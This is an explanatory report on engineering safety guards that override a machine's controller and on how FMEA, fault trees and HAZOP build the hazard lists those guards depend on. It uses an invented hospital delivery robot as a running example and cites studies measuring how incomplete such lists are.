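# How safety guard layers depend on complete hazard lists, and the systems-theoretic critique

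## What a guard layer is and why it needs a list of hazards

A guard layer, or guard, is a simple function that monitors a few of a machine's signals and overrides its controller when those signals meet a set condition. The controller is the person or program that decides what the machine does next. For example, a guard keeps a lift from moving while its doors are open, whatever button a passenger presses. Nuclear regulators also require safety functions to be separate from control. According to *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity*, Canadian rules require complete separation between a power plant's safety systems and its control systems, and similar rules are common in other countries.

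Aerospace engineers call this design run time assurance. Computer scientists often call it the Simplex architecture, in which a monitor switches from a high-performance controller to a simpler, safer one when something is about to go wrong. Crenshaw (2008) draws a general method from Lui Sha's 2001 paper on Simplex, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity," which is to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

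A guard can also back up a human controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a May 2016 flight over Arizona in which a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds while an instructor in another jet shouted "two recover" over the radio. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, a guard installed on these jets less than two years earlier, detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground. It rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the desert.

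That episode illustrates most of the vocabulary. The trigger is the sensed condition that makes a guard act, here a flight path about to hit the ground. The protective action is what the guard then does, here the roll and the pull-up. The safe state is the condition that the designers assume the protective action will reach, and in which they expect no loss. For the F-16, it was wings-level flight away from the ground.

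Three more terms, which people often confuse, concern what the guard is for. A loss is an outcome to be prevented, such as death, injury or major damage. A hazard is a system state that can lead to a loss if the surroundings are unfavourable. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual of hazard analysis, gives the example of a nuclear plant that releases radioactive material. The wind may carry the material away from the nearest town so that nobody is hurt, but the release is still a hazard, and it is the part that engineers can control. A cause is an event or condition that brings a hazard about. Leveson and Thomas warn that analysts often list causes, such as "brake failure" or "operator is distracted", as hazards.

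The difference matters for guards because one hazard may have many causes. The F-16's hazard was flight towards the ground with little room left to pull out, and its cause was a blackout. A disoriented pilot or a misread altimeter could have produced the same state, and the same trigger would have caught it. A guard that detects the hazard itself can work even if nobody foresaw the cause. Listing hazards rather than causes also keeps the list short. Leveson and Thomas suggest grouping system-level hazards once there are more than about seven to ten.

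### A delivery robot with four guards

The example throughout is an invented but ordinary hospital delivery robot, a motorised cabinet that carries medicines, meals and linen from the stores to the wards at up to 1 metre per second. Its controller is a route planner, a program that chooses the robot's corridors, lifts and speed. Four guards sit beneath the planner.

| Guard | Trigger | Protective action | Hazard it answers |
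|---|---|---|---|
| Bumper stop | Pressure on a contact strip around the base | Cut drive power and brake | The robot keeps pushing against a person or object |
| Drop sensor | Infrared sensors aimed at the floor ahead get no reflection | Brake | The robot is driving towards a stair or other edge |
| Speed cap near people | A scanner finds a person within 2 metres | Hold speed to 0.3 metres per second | The robot is too close to a person for its speed |
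| Tilt cut-off | A tilt sensor reads more than 10 degrees | Cut drive power and lock the wheels | The robot leans far enough to topple |

Three of these guards stop the robot, so they rely on the assumption that a stopped hospital robot is in a safe state and will hurt nobody. An F-16 cannot stop in flight. The speed cap leaves the planner in control and only limits the speed it commands. Hobbs and colleagues include both guards that replace the controller's command and guards that modify it, and they want a modified command to stay as close to the original as safety permits.

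A trigger also has to fire while there is still time to act, which makes it harder to set than it looks in the table. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish two sets of states. The constraint set contains every state that breaks no safety rule at that moment. The safe set contains only those from which the machine can keep following the rules, given its actual brakes and steering. Their example is a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. The car is in the constraint set because it has not hit the wall, but it is outside the safe set because it cannot stop or turn in time.

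A robot that travels at speed v, takes time t to react and then brakes at a steady rate a needs a distance of vt + v²/(2a) to stop. If the delivery robot reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 1 metre per second squared, it needs 70 centimetres to stop from its top speed and about 10 from the capped speed. The drop sensor therefore has to detect drops in the floor at least 70 centimetres ahead of the front wheels. The bumper acts only on contact, so it can do little about the first blow, which will be gentle only if the speed cap has already slowed the robot.

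### Where the arrangement comes from

Stacks of this kind go back to behaviour-based robotics, a school of the 1980s that built robots from simple reactions arranged in layers. Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, described a machine at MIT whose lowest layer, level 0, served only to avoid contact with objects. It moved the robot away from anything that approached, and one of its modules sent a halt signal whenever the sonar showed something directly ahead. Brooks debugged that layer thoroughly, never altered it afterwards, and added layers for wandering and exploring on top. The robot ran for some hours without a collision, though Brooks notes that the moving obstacles deliberately moved slowly. In some robots of the school, collision avoidance overrode any command from the upper layers. Steels's simulated Mars explorer was one, according to lecture slides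 by Wooldridge, Parsons and colleagues (2016), which put obstacle avoidance in the lowest layer and give it the highest priority. In Brooks's robot, though, a higher layer could suppress a lower layer's signals. The wandering layer replaced level 0's command to run away with its own heading, which also steered around obstacles, but Brooks describes no layer that suppressed the halt signal.

Cleaning robots brought the idea into homes. *Method and system for multi-mode coverage for an autonomous robot*, which Jones and Mass patented for iRobot, describes one with two bump sensors, four infrared cliff sensors that point down, and a sensor that detects when a wheel loses contact with the floor. The robot's behaviours run in parallel, and a priority scheme decides which one drives the motors, all on a cheap microcontroller with 256 bytes of working memory. In a later application with the same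 title, cliff avoidance takes priority over cleaning when a detector finds a vertical drop.

The clearest case of a guard beneath an arbitrary controller also comes from iRobot (2015), which published an interface that lets anyone's program drive a Roomba. In "Safe" mode the program has full control until the robot detects a cliff in its path, a dropped wheel or a live charger. The robot then stops all motors and takes control away from the program. The guard needs no information about what the program was trying to do. "Full" mode switches these protections off.

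### The argument for guards

The case for building machines this way has four steps.

1. The guard is simple enough for engineers to check it thoroughly.
2. When the trigger fires, the guard overrides the controller.
3. The guards together cover the hazards.
4. So nobody has to trust the controller, at least where safety is concerned.

Simplicity is the easiest of these to defend. Commercial aviation requires evidence about any failure more likely than about one in a billion flight hours, and engineers have no practical way to gather that for a large neural network through flight testing. A guard is smaller, and Hobbs and colleagues point out that checking it does not get harder as the controller grows more complex, because the check leaves out everything the controller does to improve performance. Engineers also don't have to repeat the check each time someone changes the controller, which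 saves a lot of work for a team that updates its planner every few weeks.

A guard's ability to override the controller depends mostly on how the system is built. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, ran a neural network and its guard on one chip but in two isolated compartments. The network's compartment has a full operating system, which brings delays and openings for attackers. The other holds a safety monitor and a simple backup controller, and the monitor disconnects the network when it detects danger. They tested the design on an inverted pendulum and a small rover, and in both the backup handled the network's unsafe behaviour. An override can still be switched off deliberately, as in the Roomba's "Full" mode, but an engineer can inspect the wiring to see whether it is there.

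The rest of this report concerns the third premise, coverage. Unlike the first two, it can't be settled by inspecting the guard. Hobbs and colleagues write each safety requirement as a function φ of the system's state x, and the requirement holds as long as φ(x) is zero or more. If two aircraft must stay 30 metres apart, φ is the distance between them minus 30. A designer with M requirements writes M such functions, and the constraint set is the set of states in which all M requirements hold. An assured guard, in their sense, keeps the system within that set for all time, regardless of the controller, provided the real machine behaves like the model of it. This is a strong guarantee, but it covers only those M requirements. If nobody wrote down requirement M + 1, the machine can violate it even while the guard works perfectly.

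The delivery robot has M = 4. Suppose the planner parks it across a fire door. No trigger fires, because the robot is touching nobody, standing on level floor and not moving. Whether this is a gap in the guards depends on whether anyone thought of blocked exits when the hospital and the manufacturer drew up the list. The guard cannot inform that decision, because its triggers and the tests engineers run on it both come from the list.

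Designers tend to list immediate hazards. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that earlier work in its field concentrated on avoiding collisions, staying on the drivable surface and checking that a manoeuvre is feasible. A command can pass those checks and still take the vehicle into a restricted area later in its journey, so somebody has to add a separate requirement to prevent that. Nesti and colleagues say that for some complex systems it is hard to write equations that cover every unsafe situation. For their rover they instead used a safety envelope, a set of limits on things like speed and distance to obstacles. This is a sensible engineering choice, similar to the delivery robot's speed cap, but it makes safety depend heavily on the designer's judgement about which limits matter.

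Supporters of guards differ on how far this conclusion goes. Nesti and colleagues treat neural networks as untrustworthy by definition and rely on the architecture to contain them. Hobbs and colleagues, who make the fullest case for guards, are more careful. They intend a guard to add confidence, but say it does not replace the need for some confidence in the controller. That caution would be hard to explain if guards were certain to cover every hazard. A controller that people have reason to trust gives some protection against hazards that nobody listed.

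Engineers usually build their hazard lists with established methods, chiefly failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), fault trees, and the hazard and operability study (HAZOP). The best-known objection to the coverage premise concerns these methods and comes from Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), Leveson argues that their assumptions about the causes of accidents are no longer complete, because they look mainly for parts that fail and for deviations that lead to failure. According to Leveson, a growing number of losses come from parts that all work as designed but interact in ways nobody foresaw, or from software that does exactly what its developers intended in a setting where that is unsafe. Leveson's alternative, an accident model called STAMP, treats safety as a matter of controlling the behaviour of the whole system, of which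 preventing failures is only one part. If Leveson is right, a careful list can still omit the accident that happens, and a guard, as one of the interacting parts, can help cause it.

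## How FMEA, fault trees and HAZOP produce the list

The three methods that Leveson criticises start from different places. In an FMEA, analysts take a part and ask how it could fail. In a fault tree, they take an unwanted event and work back to its causes. In a HAZOP, they ask how events could depart from what the designers intended. The starting point largely decides which hazards the analysts find, as the delivery robot example illustrates. The robot's scores and probabilities below are invented.

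### FMEA: starting from a part

Reliability engineers introduced FMEA for weapons systems in 1949, according to Thomas (2012) in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*. NASA used it on Apollo in the 1960s, and civil aviation and carmakers had adopted it by the 1970s. Thomas co-wrote the STPA handbook with Leveson, so this history comes from a critic of FMEA.

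FMEA starts with a list of parts and their functions, or a list of steps for a procedure such as giving a drug. For each part or step, the analysts write down how it could fail (the failure mode), the possible causes and the effect. An effect at one level becomes a failure mode at the next level up, as Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) explain in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*. For example, a worn pad makes the brake grip weakly, which makes the robot stop late. Analysts can apply the same steps to software. In Sulaman and colleagues' analysis of a car's collision avoidance system, one failure mode was false activation of the brakes, and a possible cause was a defect in the software that determines brake pressure.

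The team then scores each failure, usually from 1 to 10, for severity, likelihood of occurrence and detectability. A high detectability score normally means the failure is hard to notice in time. Multiplying the three scores gives the risk priority number, or RPN, and the team deals with the highest numbers first. Three rows of the robot's worksheet might look like this.

| Part | Failure mode and cause | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detectability | RPN |
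|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop sensor | Detects no floor because dust covers the lens | Robot brakes for no reason and delivers late | 3 | 8 | 8 | 192 |
| Brake | Grips weakly because the pads are worn | Robot stops too late and hits a person | 8 | 3 | 8 | 192 |
| Scanner | Blind on one side because a knock bent its bracket | Speed cap does not engage near a person on that side | 7 | 4 | 6 | 168 |

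The dusty sensor, which makes the robot stop for no reason and delays lunch, ties for first place with the weak brake, which can leave the robot unable to stop and injure a patient. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, use the same two sets of scores to show what is wrong with the risk priority number. Suppose the team decides that it scored severity too low and adds one point to both rows. The dusty sensor goes to 4 × 8 × 8 = 256 and the weak brake to 9 × 3 × 8 = 216, so the sensor now ranks above the brake. The same correction adds 64 to the sensor's score and only 24 to the brake's, because each extra point of severity adds occurrence × detectability to the product.

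The underlying problem is that the scores are ordinal. An 8 is worse than a 3, but the scale doesn't define how much worse, so multiplying the scores has no clear meaning. If the team renumbers the severity scale so that the old 3 becomes a 2 and the 8 stays the same, the dusty sensor scores 128 and the brake ranks first. If the old 3 becomes a 5, the sensor scores 320 and ranks first. Both new scales keep the team's agreed order of severity but give opposite priorities.

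Shebl and colleagues also report Bowles's earlier objections that only 120 of the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur as an RPN, and that some of them, such as 60 and 120, can come from 24 different combinations of scores. A scale can also run in the wrong direction. Sulaman and colleagues print a detectability scale on which 5 means that existing controls will very probably catch the fault, so, taken literally, good detection raises the priority. That may be a mistake, but the arithmetic would not reveal it.

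Shebl and colleagues compared the scores that hospital teams gave to failures in the use of two antibiotics with the hospitals' incident reports. They found little relationship between how often the teams expected a failure and how often staff reported it, but the evidence is weak because only 13 reports matched a failure on the teams' lists. The objection to multiplying the scores doesn't depend on this study. It matters for guards because a manufacturer with time to build one more would choose a hazard from the top of the worksheet, and the RPN can move a correctly identified hazard further down.

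### Fault trees: starting from an unwanted event

Bell Laboratories developed the fault tree in 1961, under a US Air Force contract, to find combinations of failures that could launch a Minuteman missile by accident. Analysts write the unwanted event at the top and ask what could cause it. They join the causes with an AND gate if all of them must occur, or an OR gate if any one is enough, then repeat the question for each cause until they reach basic events, which they don't break down further.

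Thomas reproduces an example from the original Bell study, in which the top event is the rupture of a hot-water tank. The tank ruptures if the relief valve, which is in effect a guard, fails to lift and the temperature device, the controller or the gas valve also fails.

A cut set is a combination of basic events that is enough to cause the top event. It is minimal if removing any one event would leave a combination that is no longer enough. The tank has three minimal cut sets, each of which pairs failure of the relief valve with one of the heating faults. Because the valve's failure is in all three, the valve is the part to make most reliable.

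In the delivery robot's fault tree, the top event is "robot strikes a person", meaning a strike at more than the capped speed of 0.3 metres per second. The bumper doesn't appear in the tree, because it acts only on contact. Suppose the planner and the speed cap share one scanner, as they might on a cheap robot. The probabilities are per trip.

- **Robot strikes a person** (AND)
  - A: a person steps into the robot's path (0.1)
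  - The planner does not avoid the person (OR)
    - B: the planner chooses a bad path (0.01)
    - C: the scanner misses the person (0.001)
  - The speed cap does not hold (OR)
    - C: the scanner misses the person (0.001)
    - D: the speed limiter does not act (0.001)

In symbols, the top event is A and (B or C) and (C or D). Event C satisfies both brackets by itself, so the expression reduces to A and (C or (B and D)). The minimal cut sets are therefore {A, C} and {A, B, D}. If the basic events are independent, the probability of the top event is

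P = P(A) × [P(C) + P(B)P(D) − P(B)P(C)P(D)] ≈ 0.1 × 0.00101 ≈ 0.0001,

or about one trip in 9,900. A robot that makes 40 trips a day would strike somebody roughly every eight months.

An analyst who overlooked the shared scanner would treat the planner and the speed cap as two independent defences. The planner fails to avoid a person with probability 0.01099, and the cap fails to hold with probability 0.001999. Multiplying these together and then by 0.1 gives a strike on about one trip in 455,000, or one in 31 years. The real risk is 46 times higher, and nearly all of it comes from the scanner that both defences use. Thomas cites the Challenger space shuttle as a real example of this mistake. Engineers at first believed that the primary and backup O-rings in a booster joint were independent, but low temperature and mechanical pressure affected both.

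The cut sets are useful even if the probabilities are unreliable. Thomas argues that nobody can properly assign a probability to a software error, because engineers should fix any error they know about and have no basis for estimating the probability of one they don't. A team could estimate the probability of event B by running trials and counting the bad paths, but the estimate would apply only to the conditions tested.

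### HAZOP: starting from the intended behaviour

HAZOP dates from the 1970s and is still common in the process industries, as Guiochet (2016) notes in *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML*. Usually, a team of five or six people under a leader works from a description of the design. They combine each parameter with guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse", and ask what the combination could mean. In a chemical plant, "temperature" with "more" suggests overheating, and "flow" with "reverse" suggests product flowing backwards. For each combination that makes sense, they record the deviation's causes, its consequences, existing safeguards and any action required.

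One function of the delivery robot is to drive into a lift once the doors are open. Four guide words give the following rows.

| Guide word | Deviation | Consequence | Existing guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | The robot stays in front of the open lift | It blocks a bed on its way out | None |
| Early | It drives forward before the lift car is level with the floor | It catches its wheels on the step, or falls if there is no car | Drop sensor, for the fall only |
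| Part of | It stops halfway in | The doors close on the cabinet and the lift goes out of use | None |
| As well as | It drives in and a person walks in with it | It pins the person against the back wall | Speed cap and bumper stop |

When the bumper stop in the last row acts, the robot cuts its drive power and applies its brakes, which leaves the person pinned. Masson's thesis on guards for robots, *Safety monitoring for autonomous systems* (2019), cites research which found that most accidents in human–robot interaction come from crushing a person against an object. In such accidents, shutting down the robot can make the injury worse. The team was only asking about lifts, but the HAZOP also led them to a case where the assumed safe state isn't safe.

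A HAZOP depends heavily on the choice of parameters, and Guiochet observes that the classic method has no systematic way to adapt its guide words to a new field. For robots, Guiochet takes the parameters from diagrams in UML, a standard notation for describing software and systems. The diagrams for MIRAS, a robotic walker that helps patients stand up, include the condition that the robot is in front of the patient before the patient rises. Applying the guide word "no" to this condition gives a case where the robot is out of position when the patient tries to stand, and the patient may fall. The standing-up task has nine conditions, and applying six guide words to each gives 54 possible deviations.

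Guiochet reports that the analyst for MIRAS considered 993 deviations of conditions and messages, found a meaningful interpretation for only 297, and ended with 16 hazards. In each of the three robot projects, the analysis took less than half a month of one person's work. That is little effort by the standards of safety engineering, partly because a single trained analyst did most of the work and experts checked it afterwards, whereas a classic HAZOP would have required a whole team to attend workshops.

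### From an entry to a guard

A row in a HAZOP table describes a problem in words, but a guard needs a signal, a threshold and an action. LAAS, a research laboratory in Toulouse, has worked out how to turn such a row into a guard. *Specifying Safety Monitors for Autonomous Systems Using Model-Checking* (Machin, Dufossé et al., 2014) sets out the main steps, and *SMOF* (Machin, Guiochet et al., 2018) presents the full Safety Monitoring Framework.

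1. The analysts take a hazard from the HAZOP, such as a dangerous speed.
2. They restate it as a safety invariant, a condition that must always hold, using only quantities that the guard can sense. For example, the robot's speed must not exceed 3 metres per second.
3. They add a margin, so that the guard acts before the robot breaks the invariant. The trigger might be a speed above 2 metres per second.
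4. They choose an intervention, which is LAAS's word for a protective action. Here it is the emergency brake.
5. They check that the rules for different hazards don't call for incompatible actions at the same moment.

A person can do this on paper for one quantity and one action. When several interact, this gets harder, so the framework includes a program that searches for the rules. It divides the robot's possible states into catastrophic states, which break the invariant, warning states, which can lead to a catastrophic state in one step, and safe states. It then searches for a way to assign interventions to the warning states that meets two requirements. The first is that no path may lead to a catastrophic state, written AG ¬cata in the program's temporal logic. The second is that every non-catastrophic state s must remain reachable from wherever the robot is, written AG EF s. LAAS calls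 this second requirement permissiveness, and it rules out the trivial solution of a robot that never moves.

An early case study used a factory robot from the German company KUKA, a moving platform with an arm. One of its invariants was that the arm must not extend beyond the platform above a set speed. Three bands of speed and two positions of the arm make six states, of which one is catastrophic and three are warning states. When the guard could only brake the platform, the program found no acceptable rules, because braking would also have kept the robot from ever travelling fast with its arm folded. After the researchers added a lock for the arm, the program found a solution in which the guard brakes if the arm is out when the speed enters the margin, and locks the arm if it is folded at that speed or above.

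In *Safety MOnitoring Framework (SMOF)*, Masson, Machin and colleagues (2016) report that the HAZOP of the KUKA robot produced 100 rows with some degree of harm, which the team condensed into 13 invariants. According to Masson, the guard could handle seven of them.

Masson's own case was a robot that the French company Sterela was developing to measure the brightness of runway lamps at night. The team examined 1,623 deviations, interpreted 226 and found that 97 could cause harm. These yielded ten hazards, and the guard could address four: dangerous speed, failure to clear the runway, entry into a prohibited zone, and collision. Of the other six, five became operating rules for people, such as having the control tower confirm that the runway is closed to aircraft, and one went to the mechanical designers.

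Even these four took a good deal of judgement. Sterela first planned for the robot to drive itself off the runway if an aircraft needed to land in an emergency. The analysis showed that this would require certifying the navigation, the battery and everything else involved in driving, so the team decided to have an operator fetch the robot instead. The operator has to know where the robot is, so the invariant became that it must not move while its communication link is down. The guard stops it as soon as the link fails. Masson says no method yet exists for this kind of reformulation, which depends on the user's expertise.

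Collision was harder still, because the robot has to pass a sensor 15 to 20 centimetres above the lamps, and a lamp is also an obstacle. The original laser scanners could not distinguish a lamp from a person, so the team added a third. Stopping completely near every obstacle would have made the measurements impossible, so they also added an intervention that limits turning towards the lamps. When they modelled several obstacles at once, the number of warning states rose from 16 to 94 and the search program failed to produce a solution. The team wrote the rules by hand and used a model checker, a program that examines every state of a model, to confirm that the rules met both requirements.

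For the delivery robot, the "early" row in the lift table could lead to a fifth guard. The hazard is a robot on the threshold of a lift whose car isn't level with the floor. The invariant is that the robot may be on the threshold only while the lift reports a level car and open doors. The robot needs 70 centimetres to stop from full speed, so the trigger is coming within 70 centimetres, or a little more, of the threshold without that report, and the action is to brake. The guard needs a lift signal that the robot doesn't yet receive. It will also stop the robot where people walk out of the lift, so somebody should apply the guide words to the new guard too.

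LAAS-CNRS's *Safety monitors for critical autonomous systems* reports that the lab has since applied the framework to a livestock-feeding robot. Machin and colleagues assume that the guard's sensors are perfect. The framework's proofs, like any guard's guarantee, cover only the hazards on the list.

### What each starting point hides

The robot parked across the fire door is a hard hazard to find with an FMEA, because no part has failed and the worksheet has no natural row for it. Thomas, who shares Leveson's objection, adds that analysts put effort into failures that harm nobody, like the dusty lens. They also take failures one at a time. An FMEA would have rows for the planner's bad path and the speed limiter, but none for their combination, which appears in the fault tree as the cut set {A, B, D}.

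A fault tree handles combinations well, but it can be based on a wrong requirement. Suppose a nurse runs towards the robot at 3 metres per second and the scanner detects the nurse at 2 metres, as specified. The robot takes 0.2 seconds to react and then slows by 1 metre per second every second. They meet after about half a second, with the robot still moving at roughly 0.7 metres per second, more than twice the capped speed. The scanner and the limiter have both worked, so neither C nor D has occurred. The fault is in the 2-metre requirement, which somebody chose for people who are walking.

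A HAZOP has difficulty with actions that are harmless individually but hazardous together. Suppose two delivery robots wait on either side of a lift, as their designers intended, and together leave too little room for a bed. The guide words apply to one element at a time, and neither robot has deviated from its intended behaviour. Guiochet adds that the UML diagrams don't explicitly include conditions, such as the level of light, that can change the consequences of a deviation.

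A defender of the older methods can reply that these are analysts' omissions, which the methods don't require. The top event of a fault tree can be any unwanted state, including "robot blocks a fire exit". Its branches can include design errors and human errors, so an analyst could add a fifth basic event to the robot's tree, "the 2-metre range is too short for someone running". Thomas's own examples support this reply. Thomas criticises a tree for an aircraft collision avoidance system because it omits the case where the air traffic controller doesn't notice a displayed alert. But the tree already includes a controller who takes the alert for a false alarm, a controller who runs out of time, and an encounter beyond what the alert system was designed to detect. None of these is a broken part, and an analyst could easily have added the missing case to them.

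HAZOP can be defended in a similar way, because it can find hazards that involve no failure. One of the 16 hazards in the MIRAS study was that the robot might get in the way of medical staff during an emergency, which is close to the fire-door problem. The analyst found it by applying guide words to the robot's tasks, after a workshop of safety and robotics experts had missed it.

The reply refutes the claim that these methods cannot represent accidents without failures, but a narrower criticism by Thomas still holds. A fault tree records causes that the analyst has already thought of, and the method provides no systematic way to find more and no rule for when to stop. Thomas says that in practice analysts often stop where the causes are no longer obvious, and that they tend to leave software out or put it in a single box marked "software failure". Guide words help more, because the team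 has to ask about each element even when nobody suspects a problem, but the team must still recognise the answer as dangerous. Researchers can study how many hazards are missed as a result by comparing a team's finished list with what other teams find and with the accidents that later happen.

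## How much hazard lists leave out

Researchers can measure the completeness of a machine's hazard list only indirectly, because nobody has a complete list to compare it with. Taylor (1981), in *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, studied this problem at a chemical plant and argued that analysts should know which types of hazard they have not investigated as well as which they have found.

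Completeness can mean the share of all hazards that a list includes or the share of the total risk that those hazards carry. A list that omits half the hazards may still cover nearly all the risk if the missing ones are trivial, or very little if they are serious. Most studies measure the share of hazards, because counting hazards is easier than estimating risk.

### Different teams, different lists

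The two teams whose risk scores Shebl and colleagues examined worked in parallel at two hospitals in the same English NHS trust, and both analysed the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. Although they divided the process into the same five major steps, from starting the drug to stopping or continuing it, only 17 of the 50 failures each team listed appeared on both lists.

Potts, Anderson and colleagues controlled the conditions more tightly in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (2014). They ran two workshops on the same day for a London service that monitors patients on the blood-thinning drug warfarin. Each workshop had three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer, and both used the same facilitators and diagram of the service's tasks. One group spent six hours on a healthcare version of FMEA. The other spent two hours on SWIFT,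 a "what if" technique in which facilitators ask what would happen if each task went wrong.

The FMEA group found 72 risks and the SWIFT group found 61. Only 16 of the FMEA group's risks had a full match on the SWIFT list, while 14 had a partial match and 42 had none. Of the SWIFT group's risks, 17 had a full match on the FMEA list, 11 had a partial match and 33 had none. Because each method had only one group, the study can't show how much of the difference came from the method, the people or the extra four hours.

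Some of the missing items were serious. The FMEA group gave its highest rating to 12 of the risks it wanted to pursue. None of these had a full match on the SWIFT list, and seven had no match at all, including a failure to make sure the patient understands a new dose.

Both groups also missed some of the same hazards. Earlier investigations and interviews had indicated that the most serious risks arise when patients pass between services, for example between the clinic and a family doctor. Neither group said much about these risks, because the diagram covered only tasks under the service's direct control. Neither group mentioned hygiene or needle injuries either, although the clinic takes blood samples. Similarly, if the delivery robot's analysts used a diagram that covered the robot but not the building, every team working from it would probably miss the blocked fire door.

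*Process Hazard Scenario Completeness as a Key Result Indicator* (Mukharror, Hakim and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison from the oil and gas industry. Eight HAZOP teams worked from the same drawing of a separator, a pressure vessel that splits the flow from a well into gas, oil and water. Three experts using an industry checklist agreed on 54 hazard scenarios that could occur in it. Each team found between 13 and 19 of them, or 24% to 35%. All eight considered that a blocked outlet could raise the pressure too far. None listed corrosion or erosion as a cause of leaks, and none covered the scenarios in which the vessel gets too hot or too cold.

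The marking was strict, since a team earned credit only if its worksheet stated both the cause and its consequence. Some teams may also have considered corrosion the plant inspectors' job. But eight teams under eight different leaders all made the same omission, so one careless group can't explain it.

A guard that senses the hazard itself can help even when a cause is missing from the list. The separator's relief valve offers some protection against thermal expansion, which none of the eight teams listed as a cause of overpressure. The omission can still matter, because one team's worksheet describes the valve as sized for a blocked outlet, and a cause that raised the pressure faster might overwhelm it. The valve also does not protect against a wall corroding at normal pressure.

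Comparing the lengths of lists is less informative, because some teams divide the same problem more finely than others. Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy*, reviewed 62 studies. Those that applied FMEA to radiosurgery, a treatment with narrow, precisely aimed beams, each found between 99 and 409 failure modes, but the longest list did not necessarily cover four times as many distinct problems as the shortest.

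### Estimating what neither team found

Analysts can also use the overlap between two lists to make a rough estimate of how many hazards are on neither. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from biology. A biologist catches, tags and releases some animals, then checks how many in a second catch have tags. If half the second catch has tags, the first catch was probably about half the population.

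With hazards, the first team's list supplies the tags and the second team's list is the second catch. Suppose the teams list N1 and N2 hazards, of which N12 are on both lists. The first team has found a fraction N12/N2 of the second team's hazards. If it has found the same fraction of all N hazards, then N1/N = N12/N2, and so

N = N1 × N2 / N12.

Caseley, Guerra and Froome, in *Measuring Hazard Identification*, applied this formula to two contractors competing for a UK Ministry of Defence project. The equipment was for a mobile platform on land, which makes this the closest of these studies to a delivery robot. Both contractors used HAZOP, checklists and experience from similar projects. They spent almost the same amount of time, 344 and 350 hours, on three tasks related to finding hazards.

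Midway through the assessment, an independent safety auditor compared the two contractors' lists. One had 46 hazards and the other 40, with 22 in common, which gives an estimated total of 46 × 40 / 22, or about 84. Together they had listed 64, so about 20 were still missing. Each contractor had missed even simple hazards that the other had listed. One left out excessive vibration, and the other left out inadequate ventilation.

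At the end of the assessment, a second auditor, who had not seen the first comparison, counted 40 hazards from one contractor and 41 from the other, with 35 in common. The estimated total was now about 47, and the contractors had together found 46. Each contractor's share of the estimated total had risen from about half to more than 85%.

Caseley and colleagues suggest that the analysis had matured. That is plausible but can't fully explain the drop, because better analysis should raise the share of hazards found without shrinking the total. The project also abandoned some optional features, and excluding them lowers the midpoint estimate to about 67. Even then, the contractors had already listed 56 different hazards at the midpoint, more than the total of 47 estimated at the end. They must have merged or dropped some entries, or the second auditor must have matched them more generously.

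For the two hospital teams, the formula gives 50 × 50 / 17, or about 147 failures. Together, their lists contain 83 different failures, so about 64 would be on neither list. This is a calculation from the teams' counts, not a finding by Shebl and colleagues.

Potts and colleagues' own estimate for the warfarin service was 190 risks, which they reached by counting each partial match as half a match and using a slightly different version of the formula. The estimate depends heavily on how partial matches are counted. The simple formula gives about 150 risks if they count as full matches and about 270 if they are ignored. Before the team introduced partial matches, the two researchers who compared the lists had reached only moderate agreement on which risks matched (a kappa of 0.48, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement).

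Matching is hard partly because teams describe the same hazard at different levels of detail. One defence contractor listed a stressful working environment, inadequate training and inadequate technical manuals, while the other wrote "human error". If an auditor fails to recognise a match, the number of shared hazards (N12) comes out too low and the estimated total too high. The contractors' different designs had a similar effect, since a hazard that exists in only one design can't appear on both lists.

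Other errors make the estimate too low. The formula assumes that the teams work independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find. Teams that use the same checklist or learned from the same textbook tend to find the same hazards, which increases the overlap and makes the lists look more complete than they are. Teams that deliberately search in different places overlap less, which makes the estimate too high.

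Hazards that are easy to find cause trouble even when the teams don't communicate. Suppose the delivery robot has 40 hazards, 20 obvious and 20 obscure. Two teams each have a 90% chance of finding any given obvious hazard and a 10% chance of finding any given obscure one.

- Each team finds, on average, 18 obvious hazards and 2 obscure ones, or 20 in all.
- They share about 16.2 obvious hazards and 0.2 obscure ones, or 16.4 in all.
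- The estimated total is 20 × 20 / 16.4, or about 24.

The teams have found about 24 different hazards between them, so by this estimate they have found nearly everything, but they have missed 16. More generally, if each team finds hazard i with probability pᵢ, the formula gives roughly N × (mean of p)² / (mean of p²). This equals N when all hazards are equally likely to be found and is smaller otherwise.

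The separator study shows how uneven these probabilities can be. Of the 18 kinds of scenario in its results, the eight teams all found one and all missed eight others. Comparing the teams' lists would not have revealed those eight. A low estimate such as the contractors' 47 therefore deserves suspicion even though the lists agree closely, while a high one such as 147 may partly result from strict matching.

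Suokas, whose earlier experiments Caseley and colleagues describe, proposed three measures that don't require an estimate of the unseen total.

- **Reliability** is the number of hazards one team found, divided by the number that all the teams in the experiment found.
- **Coverage** is the number a method found, divided by the number found in the experiment that the method is meant to look for.
- **Validity** is the share of the hazards in accident reports that the method also found.

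In Suokas's experiments, HAZOP scored 89% for coverage and 71% for validity. Its reliability for hazards reached 100% in only one of three studies. It fell as low as 50% when Suokas also counted the events and standing conditions that could lead to an accident. In one case, the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards.

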